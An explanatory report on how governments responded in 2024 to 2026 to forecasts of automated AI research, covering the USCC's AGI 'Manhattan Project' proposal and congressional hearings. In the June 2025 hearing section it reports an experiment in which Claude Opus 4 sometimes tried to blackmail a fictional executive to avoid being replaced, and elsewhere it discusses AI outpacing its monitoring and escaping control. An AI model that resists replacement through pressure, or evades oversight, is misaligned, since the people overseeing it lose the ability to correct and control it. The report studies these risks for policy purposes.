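# How governments responded to AI developers' claims that AI research will soon be automated, 2024 to 2026

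## What the developers said and when

Automated AI research and development (AI R&D) is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. In its full form, the AI writes the code, runs the experiments and chooses which ones to try, with little or no human labour. Since mid-2024, people in or close to the leading AI companies have predicted when this will happen, with most of the dates falling between 2026 and 2028. Legislators, heads of government and official scientific panels have responded in different ways. Some repeated the dates, some dismissed them, and some asked for evidence. Others took them as a reason to race China, or wrote bills to monitor or ban automated AI R&D.

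Governments are concerned about what might follow if the forecasts came true. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, set out the main worries in a 2026 report. Models could gain dangerous abilities in hacking or designing viruses faster than anyone can build defences. Companies could lose control of models that improve more quickly than the systems for monitoring them. A company that kept its best models to itself could gain a great deal of power over everyone else. IFP considers these risks hard to evaluate on existing evidence but plausible enough to prepare for.

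### Helping, replacing and accelerating

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system helps build a more capable successor, which then does the same. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the full version as a system that can autonomously design and develop its own successor. The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that such a loop would make AI capabilities rise very fast. The mathematician I. J. Good used the phrase in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that matches people at most or all cognitive work, though official texts define it in different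 ways. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive work.

People use terms such as "recursive self-improvement" to make three different claims: that AI helps with AI research, that AI will do all of it, and that progress will become much faster once it does. News coverage often conflates them. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted Anthropic on AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research and called this recursive self-improvement, although people were still directing the research. A few months earlier, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* had applied the term to something different, models that keep learning after their release.

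Going from helping researchers to replacing them entirely is a large step because the job has two different parts. Favaro and Clark call one part engineering, which includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing model training. The other is research in the narrow sense, which means deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. By 2026, AI had gone much further with the engineering. Partial automation is also limited by Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If AI did 70% of the work of AI research instantly and people did the remaining 30% at their old speed, the whole would go at most about 3.3 times as fast (1/0.3). Anthropic has already seen this on a small scale, as human review became the bottleneck when Claude produced more code.

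Full automation would remove the human limits on AI research, but computing power would still limit it, because a million artificial researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* assumes that full automation has happened and examines whether AI would then become dramatically more capable through better software alone, on existing hardware. Forethought's researchers expect much faster progress, while IFP allows that full automation might only keep the present trend going.

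### The dated forecasts

On 4 June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had just left OpenAI's Superalignment team, released "Situational Awareness", a book-length essay whose forecast started the argument in policy circles. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he wrote that simple extrapolation could easily take AI to the level of the best human AI researchers, or beyond, by the end of 2027. Allowing a year or two for the last difficult parts of the job, he expected research to run ten times faster by 2028 and superintelligence to exist by the end of the decade. Kannegieter (2024) criticised the essay in Lawfare in August 2024 for resting on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

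He estimated that the chips companies would own by 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred people at a leading laboratory in 2024. He also estimated that better methods were already raising the useful output of a given amount of computing by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. At that rate, output would grow 100,000-fold in a decade, and he thought the artificial researchers could achieve that in a year.

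Aschenbrenner accepted that limited computing power would keep a millionfold increase in research effort from speeding up progress by anything near a millionfold. He estimated a tenfold speedup because he expected automated researchers to waste fewer experiments on bugs, develop better intuitions and learn more from small trials. That estimate is a judgment, and much of his argument depends on it. He also included what he considered perhaps the most compelling counterargument, from his friend James Bradbury: if extra researchers speed up progress so much, why don't the tens of thousands of machine learning academics contribute more to progress at the leading companies?

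Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) listed among the essay's main claims that lax security would let key AGI breakthroughs leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, and that superintelligence would become America's most important national defence project.

In an October 2025 livestream, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said the company expected to have systems that could do AI research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the 2028 system as a "true automated AI researcher". These dates were targets as much as predictions, since OpenAI was announcing what it intended to build.

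In May 2026, Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research*, an issue of his newsletter, that there was at least a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor with no human involved would exist by the end of 2028. He did not expect one in 2026, but he thought someone might show a smaller model, well short of the most advanced, training its successor from start to finish within a year or two.

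Clark based his case on public test results. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures the length of task that AI systems can complete 50% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. AI systems did worse than human researchers on another test, PostTrainBench, which requires them to improve a small model by further training. The best systems scored 25% to 28% in spring 2026, compared with 51% for the versions human researchers had made.

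Clark also conceded that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, but he thought this limitation mattered less than it seemed to. He said the field mostly advances when people enlarge a working system, see what breaks and fix it, and that AI was getting good at this. Whether readers accept his forecast will depend largely on how much of AI's progress they credit to rare insights such as the transformer, the design behind current language models. Clark was confident about engineering but left open how much of research AI could take over.

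In their June piece, he and Favaro gave no date but wrote that full recursive self-improvement, though not inevitable, "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". They described three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people still set its direction, or AI reaches full recursive self-improvement. They thought the evidence pointed towards the second. They also wanted the world to be able to slow or pause development, if developers could verify that their competitors had done the same. By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government for something similar, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

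Anthropic's Clark was writing about AI R&D with no humans involved, while OpenAI's stated aim for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works under human supervision. Summaries such as IFP's often shorten both to "full automation by 2028", which obscures the difference. In Clark's reading, Google DeepMind has been the most cautious of the three large American developers, saying only that automation of alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) should happen when feasible. A simple forecasting model from METR, cited by IFP, projects that AI will do more than 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032.

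### What happened in September 2026

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the intern target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as AI that can complete clearly specified pieces of research "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. The company repeated the March 2028 date and reported strong progress towards it.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics", but the figures the company released are fairly detailed. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every workday of human labour. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself. Before June, agents had done fewer workdays than humans. The median researcher by AI use used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. As eWeek's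 *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

The same post shows that "under human direction" still meant substantial human involvement. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to enlarge or pause a system. OpenAI added that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

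### How much of the work AI does at the end of 2026

Anthropic similarly reported heavy use of AI under human direction. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output, which the company suspects is also somewhat high.

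Anthropic also has a formal threshold for automated R&D, and reports on it in the system card, the safety document that accompanies each new model. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives two tests: whether the model could substitute for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, and whether AI has caused a "dramatic" acceleration of progress. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 met neither. In September it wrote that a stronger model, Mythos 5.1, remained "well below" the capability of its human researchers and engineers. In November it concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the November decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), because he thought an outside estimate published days earlier showed that the dramatic acceleration was already under way.

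For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers studied internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

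In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also assessed the models Anthropic had in mid-July. It agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So at the end of 2026, AI is plainly helping with AI research, and probably a lot, but neither company reports that AI has replaced its researchers. It is less clear whether this help is speeding up AI progress in general. IFP notes that independent tests of public models by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August.

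### Who in government can answer

A legislature can call executives to testify, demand documents, fund agencies, and pass laws that require disclosure or ban an activity. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let members read what the public version of METR's report leaves out. But legislation is slow compared with forecasts that look only two or three years ahead.

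Presidents, prime ministers and the European Commission can act sooner under existing law. They can negotiate with other governments, and national governments can also restrict chip exports and direct intelligence agencies to find out what foreign developers are doing. Leaders' speeches also have some effect, because companies and other states can learn from them which forecasts the government takes seriously.

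Testing institutes do the technical work. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and Britain has the AI Security Institute. Their staff can measure what a model can do, but they can learn little from a finished model about how fast research is moving inside the company that made it. METR needed staffing data, figures on computing power and scores for unreleased models to form its view. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and the authority to advise senior officials directly.

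Official expert assessments, such as the International AI Safety Report, summarize the published evidence for governments, including how strong it is and where specialists disagree. They carry no power to compel anyone, so the experts who write them, like most officials, rely heavily on what the companies choose to publish. In a January 2026 report covered by Axios, researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that policymakers lacked reliable visibility into the automation of AI research and depended too much on voluntary disclosure. They recommended targeted reporting requirements but warned that badly designed ones could backfire.

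## The 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI

On 19 November 2024, less than six months after Aschenbrenner released "Situational Awareness", the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) urged Congress to fund a national race to AGI. Congress created this advisory body in 2000 to monitor how trade and economic ties with China affect American security. The USCC holds hearings and sends Congress recommendations every year, but it cannot make law or fund a programme itself.

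The AGI programme came first among the ten recommendations, out of 32, that the commission considered most important. According to USCC's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024), all 12 members voted to approve the report. The report was long and also covered Taiwan, the Middle East and unsafe consumer goods, so the vote is weak evidence of how firmly each member believed in the AGI proposal.

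### The programme and its definition of AGI

The commission wanted a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities" in every area of thinking, and added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

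The two halves of this definition set different standards. A system could match people at every kind of mental work without beating the best physicists at physics and the best lawyers at law. One that beat them all would usually count as superintelligence. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete on the day of the report, that it was unclear what achieving the goal would mean. The difference also affects the case for the programme, since a system that outdid every human expert would give its owner a much bigger advantage than one that equalled a competent professional.

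Under either interpretation, AGI could do AI research. The commission was therefore asking Congress to fund the development of a system that could automate AI R&D, but its recommendation does not mention this or what might follow from it.

The commission proposed giving the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, along with funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress normally funds federal agencies one year at a time, so longer contracts would make it easier for companies to commit to facilities that take years to build.

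The commission also wanted the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the higher of two ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government require suppliers to fill some orders before others. A manufacturer of chips or electrical transformers that could not supply everyone on time would have to fill DX orders for the AGI programme before any lower-rated or ordinary commercial orders. The commission did not list the items it had in mind, but AI data centres need chips, power equipment and cooling, so the rating could have affected many other customers.

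Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, reported for Reuters that the commission had given no specific investment strategy. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had suggested the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on contracts with industry. Both did, but the Army directed the Manhattan Project, owned its plants and kept them secret. Kuiken's description sounds closer to a very large government purchase from companies that would go on running their own research.

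### The argument for a crash programme

The argument for the programme is that AGI is coming soon, the first country to get it will gain a decisive advantage, and China is racing to be that country, so the American government must fund an effort to get there first. This argument is pieced together from the report's chapter on emerging technologies and commissioners' public statements, as the commission never set it out in this order. It is a clear example of race framing, the view that the need to reach advanced AI before a rival should largely decide policy.

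The commission offered the least support for the claim that AGI was near, and it gave no date. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, compared the two countries' chips, computing power, models, data and workforces, and cited a McKinsey estimate that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. None of this is evidence of when anyone might build AGI. Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all of them in passages recommending the race. Kuiken later told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", which describes the companies' goal but not how close they were to reaching it.

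The commission did not get this evidence from its main hearing on the subject either. It took testimony from 59 experts at six hearings in 2024, including one in February on AI and other emerging technologies. USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024) lists nine witnesses for that hearing, who came from think tanks such as RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a law firm, a cybersecurity company, a defence software company and a government commission on biotechnology. No frontier developer testified. The panel on military AI discussed how the Chinese armed forces might use the technology for targeting, command and propaganda, none of which depends on AGI.

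The commission based its claim that coming first would be decisive on a general point about technology. It wrote in the chapter that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies, especially those with first-mover advantages, "will tip the balance of power in its favor". At a hearing on the report, Kuiken applied this to AGI, saying the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached it first, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, had given a different reason in February, arguing that "parity means the West is losing" because China has four times America's population. If China merely matched American productivity, he said, it could have four times the economic output and perhaps four times the military.

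Helberg's arithmetic supports staying ahead in technology generally, over decades, but it does not show that reaching AGI a year early would be decisive. Aschenbrenner argued that it could be, because AGI would automate AI research and a country could then turn a short lead into a very long one. The commission did not use this argument, though it is probably the best reason for treating AGI differently from batteries or quantum computers, which the commission covered in the same chapter.

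That omission makes it hard to say how much Aschenbrenner influenced the proposal. He had predicted that the US government would start its own AGI project before the end of the decade, because he thought that private companies could not keep their secrets from foreign spies and that no start-up should be in charge of superintelligence. The commission reached a similar conclusion without giving either reason, and its recommendation contains no requirements for security or for keeping AGI under control. The commission did not cite his essay, and Kuiken presented the idea as his own. The essay was widely discussed in Washington that summer, so it likely had some influence, but the only evidence is the resemblance.

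Even if AGI were near and decisive, the government would not necessarily have to pay for it. American companies were already ahead and spending heavily. The commission itself reported that American multinationals in high-tech industries spent $529 billion on research and development in 2021, compared with $154 billion for Chinese firms. Helberg told Reuters that energy was a major bottleneck for training large models and suggested faster permits for data centres as one way the government could help. Congress could speed up permits without funding AGI development.

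Some of the proposal's supporters had a stake in it. The contracts would go to leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and Helberg was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the American government. That is a reason to look for evidence beyond his word, though it does not make him wrong.

### Was China racing?

Helberg told Reuters on the day the report came out that "China is racing towards AGI." The commission had collected considerable evidence that China was trying hard to lead in AI. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. By one estimate, state-led investment in the Chinese chip industry had exceeded $150 billion since 2014. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models by June 2024, and the armed forces were buying AI for drones and surveillance.

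Lovely objected that wanting to lead the world in AI is different from trying to build AGI, and that the commission had shown only that China wanted to lead. The 2017 plan set a target of one trillion yuan for the size of China's AI industry in 2030. Lovely compared this target with market forecasts and judged it a sign of ordinary industrial ambition. He did not rule out that China was pursuing AGI, but he asked why the report included no solid evidence of this if the commission had any.

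The commission's own comparison also showed little sign of a close race. Chinese manufacturers were around five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. More than a dozen tech industry insiders and engineers told The New York Times in February 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind American ones in generative AI, and Alibaba's chairman put the gap at two years or more. By June, however, some analysts thought the best Chinese models had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4 on certain measures, although GPT-4 was by then more than a year old.

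The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen went further in a comment that Lovely added to his article. He passed on an account by Steve Hsu, a physicist who had long warned of China's technological strength and had just met investors, officials and researchers there. Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race among the people he met, who were confident that China could follow a few years behind and make money by deploying the technology cheaply. This is a second-hand report of one man's conversations, and a secret state programme would not have come up in them. But it was about AGI, unlike most of the evidence in the commission's chapter.

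One reply from supporters of the proposal is that the evidence may be secret. The commission received classified briefings and can put what it learns from them in a classified annex, so the published report need not contain everything its members knew. But Kuiken did not appeal to secret findings when he explained his thinking to Axios. He said he had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they thought. He seems to have been arguing for action without such a finding.

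His argument is the other reply, and it gained force in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, a surprise of the kind he had warned about. But DeepSeek's success showed what a Chinese company could do, and did not reveal a crash programme run by the Chinese state. His reasoning is also difficult to defend because, if the United States must always assume that China may be about to pull ahead, a lack of evidence can never count against racing. Preparing for the worst makes sense when a false alarm does little harm, but in this case it could do a lot of harm, because an American effort might provoke the Chinese effort it was meant to beat.

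Lovely compared this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped justify a large military build-up. It later turned out that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the United States had dozens.

### What winning would mean

Gwern also asked what the United States would do after winning. If it reached AGI a year or two before China, Gwern argued, other countries would know that AGI was possible, know more about how to build it, and have strong reason to hurry. To keep its lead, the United States would have to stop them, perhaps by hacking their laboratories or threatening air strikes. Gwern saw little point in winning if the United States was unwilling to do such things. The natural reply is Aschenbrenner's point that automated research could lengthen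 a short lead, but this holds only if limited computing power does not slow that research too much. Even with a longer lead, the government would have to decide how to use it.

The commissioners said less about the possibility that nobody would control AGI. When Axios asked about this, Kuiken said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way" that the country would have to confront. He addressed which government should have AGI, but not whether any government could control it. If the system escapes control, building it first offers no protection, and hurrying probably increases the danger.

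The commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, was asked whether racing towards AGI called for more regulation. He said that he was not concerned about a lack of it at that point, and would worry more if America were "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". When people see developing a technology as a race, they often respond to questions about its safety by talking about who is ahead, as Schriver did, and any precaution then looks like help for the rival.

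Taking the rivalry with China seriously need not lead to a crash programme. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, who took it as seriously as the commissioners did, recommended at the February 2024 hearing that the United States improve its own capabilities, slow China's most dangerous ones and shape rules for the technology, in some cases together with China. The two governments held talks on AI risks in Geneva that May. The commission mentioned the talks in its chapter but regarded them as "surface-level engagement".

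### The sabotage objection

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a different case against the idea in "Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplied data for training AI models. They agreed that superintelligence could give one country a decisive advantage, but argued that its rivals would act to prevent it.

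China would have a strong reason to stop an American crash programme before it finished, because the United States might be able to dominate China if the programme succeeded, and China could suffer along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of what they had built. China could start with espionage, move on to cyberattacks that quietly ruined training runs, and in the extreme case attack the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A Manhattan Project for AI would be a tempting target, since it would need enormous data centres that are hard to hide and defend. Germany and Japan did not know about the original project, whereas the commission proposed this one in public.

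The sabotage argument has weak points. To time an attack, China would have to know how close the United States was to superintelligence, and much of the relevant progress is in software developed inside companies, where even American officials see little of it. Attacking American data centres would also risk war with a nuclear power, so the threat might not be believable. And private companies racing towards superintelligence would give China much the same motive for sabotage as a government project would. Dropping the Manhattan Project would therefore not remove the danger, although openly declaring a state bid for AGI would probably increase it. The commission's supporters could add that the United States should respond to the threat by protecting its laboratories better rather than by letting China go first.

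### What became of the proposal

In February 2025 the commissioners were still presenting their report to Congress and the new administration. Axios found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, but Congress was busy with the budget. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released that July, relied mainly on private companies and did not propose that the government acquire AGI.

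The closest thing to the commission's programme was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. He called for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project and said the United States was in a race for dominance in AI, but the mission's content was quite different from what the commission had proposed. Trump directed the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models on that data, and build AI agents that could test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The department was to apply the models and agents to problems in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology, new materials and semiconductors.

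The Genesis Mission treats AI as a tool for other sciences. Unlike the commission's proposal, the executive order does not set AGI as a goal or give AI companies' purchase orders priority over everyone else's. It does aim to automate research, which is close to what the developers forecast, but mostly research in physics, chemistry and biology. Better chips could speed up AI development indirectly, but the order leaves the design of the next generation of AI models to the companies.

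The claim that the United States was racing China to AGI outlasted the proposal for a Manhattan Project. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which humans fight an army of machines, and described the machines as a form of AGI. He then warned that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI" (U.S. Congress, 2025). Helberg had made the same claim about China the previous November, and Krishnamoorthi added a fear of rogue AI. The bill he was promoting was far more modest than a crash programme, and would stop the federal government from using Chinese and Russian AI models.

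USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a March 2026 working paper by the commission's own researchers, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary but focuses on a different kind of competition, the use of AI in Chinese manufacturing. Chinese companies release AI models that anyone can download and run on modest hardware. Manufacturers use these models and produce industrial data that foreigners do not have, and that data helps improve the next models. *Two Loops* warns that China could build a lasting advantage this way even if the United States kept the best training chips out of its hands. In that kind of competition, reaching AGI first would not be enough, because much of the benefit would go to whichever country used AI most widely.

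## What legislators asked at hearings

From 2024 on, members of Congress raised AGI or automated AI R&D at several hearings, and some of them understood the issue well. Committees could question developers about their forecasts, but members rarely asked what those forecasts were based on. House members tended to turn the discussion to beating China.

### Former insiders in the Senate, September 2024

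On 17 September 2024 the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law heard from four people who had worked in or overseen large AI companies. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 to 2023. William Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI researching ways to control AI systems before resigning that February. Margaret Mitchell had worked at Google, and David Evan Harris at Meta.

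*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) reports that many people inside AI companies thought AGI was achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some thought within one to three. Toner did not claim to know who was right. She wrote that experts "disagree wildly" and that there was no neutral way to decide between them.

Saunders himself, in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), called it plausible that someone could build AGI "in as little as three years". His main evidence was OpenAI's new o1 model, which he said had gone from failing to qualify for an international computing competition to winning a gold medal. That is fast progress, but contest problems are a small part of what AGI would have to do, and Saunders conceded that significant gaps remained. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes him as seeing "at least a 10% chance" of something catastrophically dangerous within about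 three years. A 10% chance may well justify new laws, but it is a much weaker claim than a prediction that AGI will arrive by 2027.

Neither statement mentions AI doing AI research, so the senators had to make that connection themselves.

Blumenthal mentioned 10 or 20 years in his opening remarks, then repeated the shortest estimate, saying that "one to three years has been the latest prediction", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024). Toner had attributed that range only to some insiders. Blumenthal used it to argue for acting quickly on a plan he and Hawley had drafted, which included licences for high-risk AI development and an independent oversight body.

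Hawley came closer to questioning the forecasts. He said the executives who had testified before "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying", but he was referring to their optimistic promises to workers. Later he asked Toner whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. She replied that it depended entirely on how fast the company's research progressed. She had serious concerns if its most aggressive predictions were correct, and was somewhat less worried if they were wrong.

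Hawley was short of time and asked about China rather than following up on how fast the research was going and how an outsider could find out. He invited Toner to explain why competition was a poor excuse for doing nothing, and she answered that China regulated its AI companies quite heavily and was scrambling to keep up.

The witnesses suggested ways to find out what was happening inside the companies. Toner's written testimony recommended transparency rules covering internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own models, often before release. When Senator Dick Durbin asked whether the government had enough expertise to regulate the industry, Mitchell suggested that officials could work inside the companies under confidentiality agreements and inspect their systems.

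### The Select Committee, June 2025

The tone had changed by 8 May 2025, when Sam Altman of OpenAI and executives of Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave urged the Senate Commerce Committee to take a hands-off approach, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). On 25 June the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", which included the most direct exchange about automated AI R&D at any of these hearings.

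The three witnesses were Jack Clark of Anthropic; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official representing the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Thomas Mahnken, who ran the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank. Clark told the committee that "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could be built by late 2026 or early 2027. Beall distinguished a commercial and military race against China from a race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time".

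Late in the hearing, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked Clark how the United States could "best harness" automated AI R&D while keeping Chinese systems from gaining the same ability. He first said that modern AI differs from older software because it in effect writes its own rules, and that it would soon be able to conduct its own research and development, sometimes in ways people could not control (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, official transcript, 2025).

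Moran had taken the forecast as given and asked only who would benefit. Clark called the matter "a fundamental opportunity and challenge". He wanted the intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese systems could do AI R&D, and the government to work with American companies to understand the risks at home. As an example of those risks, he cited an experiment he had described earlier, in which Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to replace it. He said nobody would want such a system to design its own successor, so developers had to solve the safety problems or "you will lose the race".

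Moran did not ask how much of Anthropic's own research Claude was already doing, and Clark, who could have given a figure, did not volunteer one. Anthropic later disclosed that Claude's share of the company's code was rising steeply at the time of the hearing.

Moran then asked what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall answered that danger starts once an AGI-level system can "build itself and build its successors", and that the government needed to be testing for this. Moran said he absolutely agreed, and added that the United States had to win the race. They agreed on less than it seemed, because Moran had asked about a line for China, while Beall's line marks a danger wherever the system is built, including in California. If both countries must stop at that line, reaching it first would not be a win. Nobody asked how an inspector would recognise that a company had reached it.

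In *Congress Asks Better Questions* (2025), Mowshowitz described Moran's question as one about "strategic surprise". Moran did not use the phrase, but it fits his worry that a rival might gain this ability unnoticed. The next month, Toner's employer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), held an expert workshop on the subject. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI*, calls increasingly automated AI R&D a potential source of "major strategic surprise" but notes that experts disagree about how likely that is.

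Two Democrats were more worried about losing control of AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi argued that nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, until they knew it was safe. He was working on a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. But a rule about release would do little about automated AI R&D, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

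Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked the broadest question. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Her question treated loss of control as a shared danger rather than treating AI as a race between countries. But she had spent most of her five minutes on agency budgets and power grids, and she asked the witnesses to reply in writing. The official transcript includes no replies.

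Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, took nearly the opposite view, arguing that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. He called for "the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project" and asked Clark whether that comparison was right. Clark said it was partly wrong, because private companies had built the technology, but he would keep the Manhattan Project's priority on securing key resources, which for AI meant energy and computing power.

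#### What Clark's date was used for

Clark repeated his date through the morning to support several requests. He told Darin LaHood that truly transformative technology would arrive around the end of 2026, so Congress needed a federal framework. He told Seth Moulton that time was so short that states should remain free to act if Congress did not. He also wanted 50 gigawatts of power for the industry by 2027, tighter controls on chip sales to China and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies. More power, weaker Chinese rivals and a large government customer would help Anthropic. State or federal regulation would probably burden the company, which makes the forecast harder to dismiss as a sales pitch.

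Ro Khanna of California asked Clark whether some high-risk uses of AI should require third-party checks, even if the checkers only confirmed that a company had met its own standards. Clark thought it was too early to require them because government and industry first had to agree on the tests. Khanna asked when that needed to happen, and Clark said ideally within a year, before powerful AI arrived.

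By Clark's own forecast, this would have left Congress perhaps six months to pass a law and put it into effect. Mowshowitz thought the right answer was simply yes. In Clark's defence, a law that requires tests before anyone knows what to measure can lock in bad tests. But Congress could have started work on the legal duty to test while experts developed the tests. Khanna did not press this point.

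The forecasting researcher Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the hearing the "most AGI-serious" discussion Congress had ever held. Members took away different lessons. Representative André Carson, who attended, said in a 2026 opening statement that the hearing had made clear the stakes of competition with China. When recalling it, he did not mention superintelligence or automated research.

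### Hammond's warning, September 2025

Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gave the fullest account of recursive self-improvement. He testified on 17 September 2025 to a House Oversight subcommittee chaired by Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), the other witnesses were Kinsey Fabrizio of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade body, and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution.

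Hammond argued that developers can in principle use reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for succeeding at a task, to make AI superhuman at anything where success can be objectively measured, beginning with mathematics and programming. AI research draws heavily on both, so models trained in them could help build their own successors. He expected at least one sudden jump in the power and efficiency of the leading models once such models surpassed the best human researchers. He was unsure what would follow. Shortages of computing power, data and energy might hold back progress, or one or two breakthroughs might lead to systems that could keep learning without limit.

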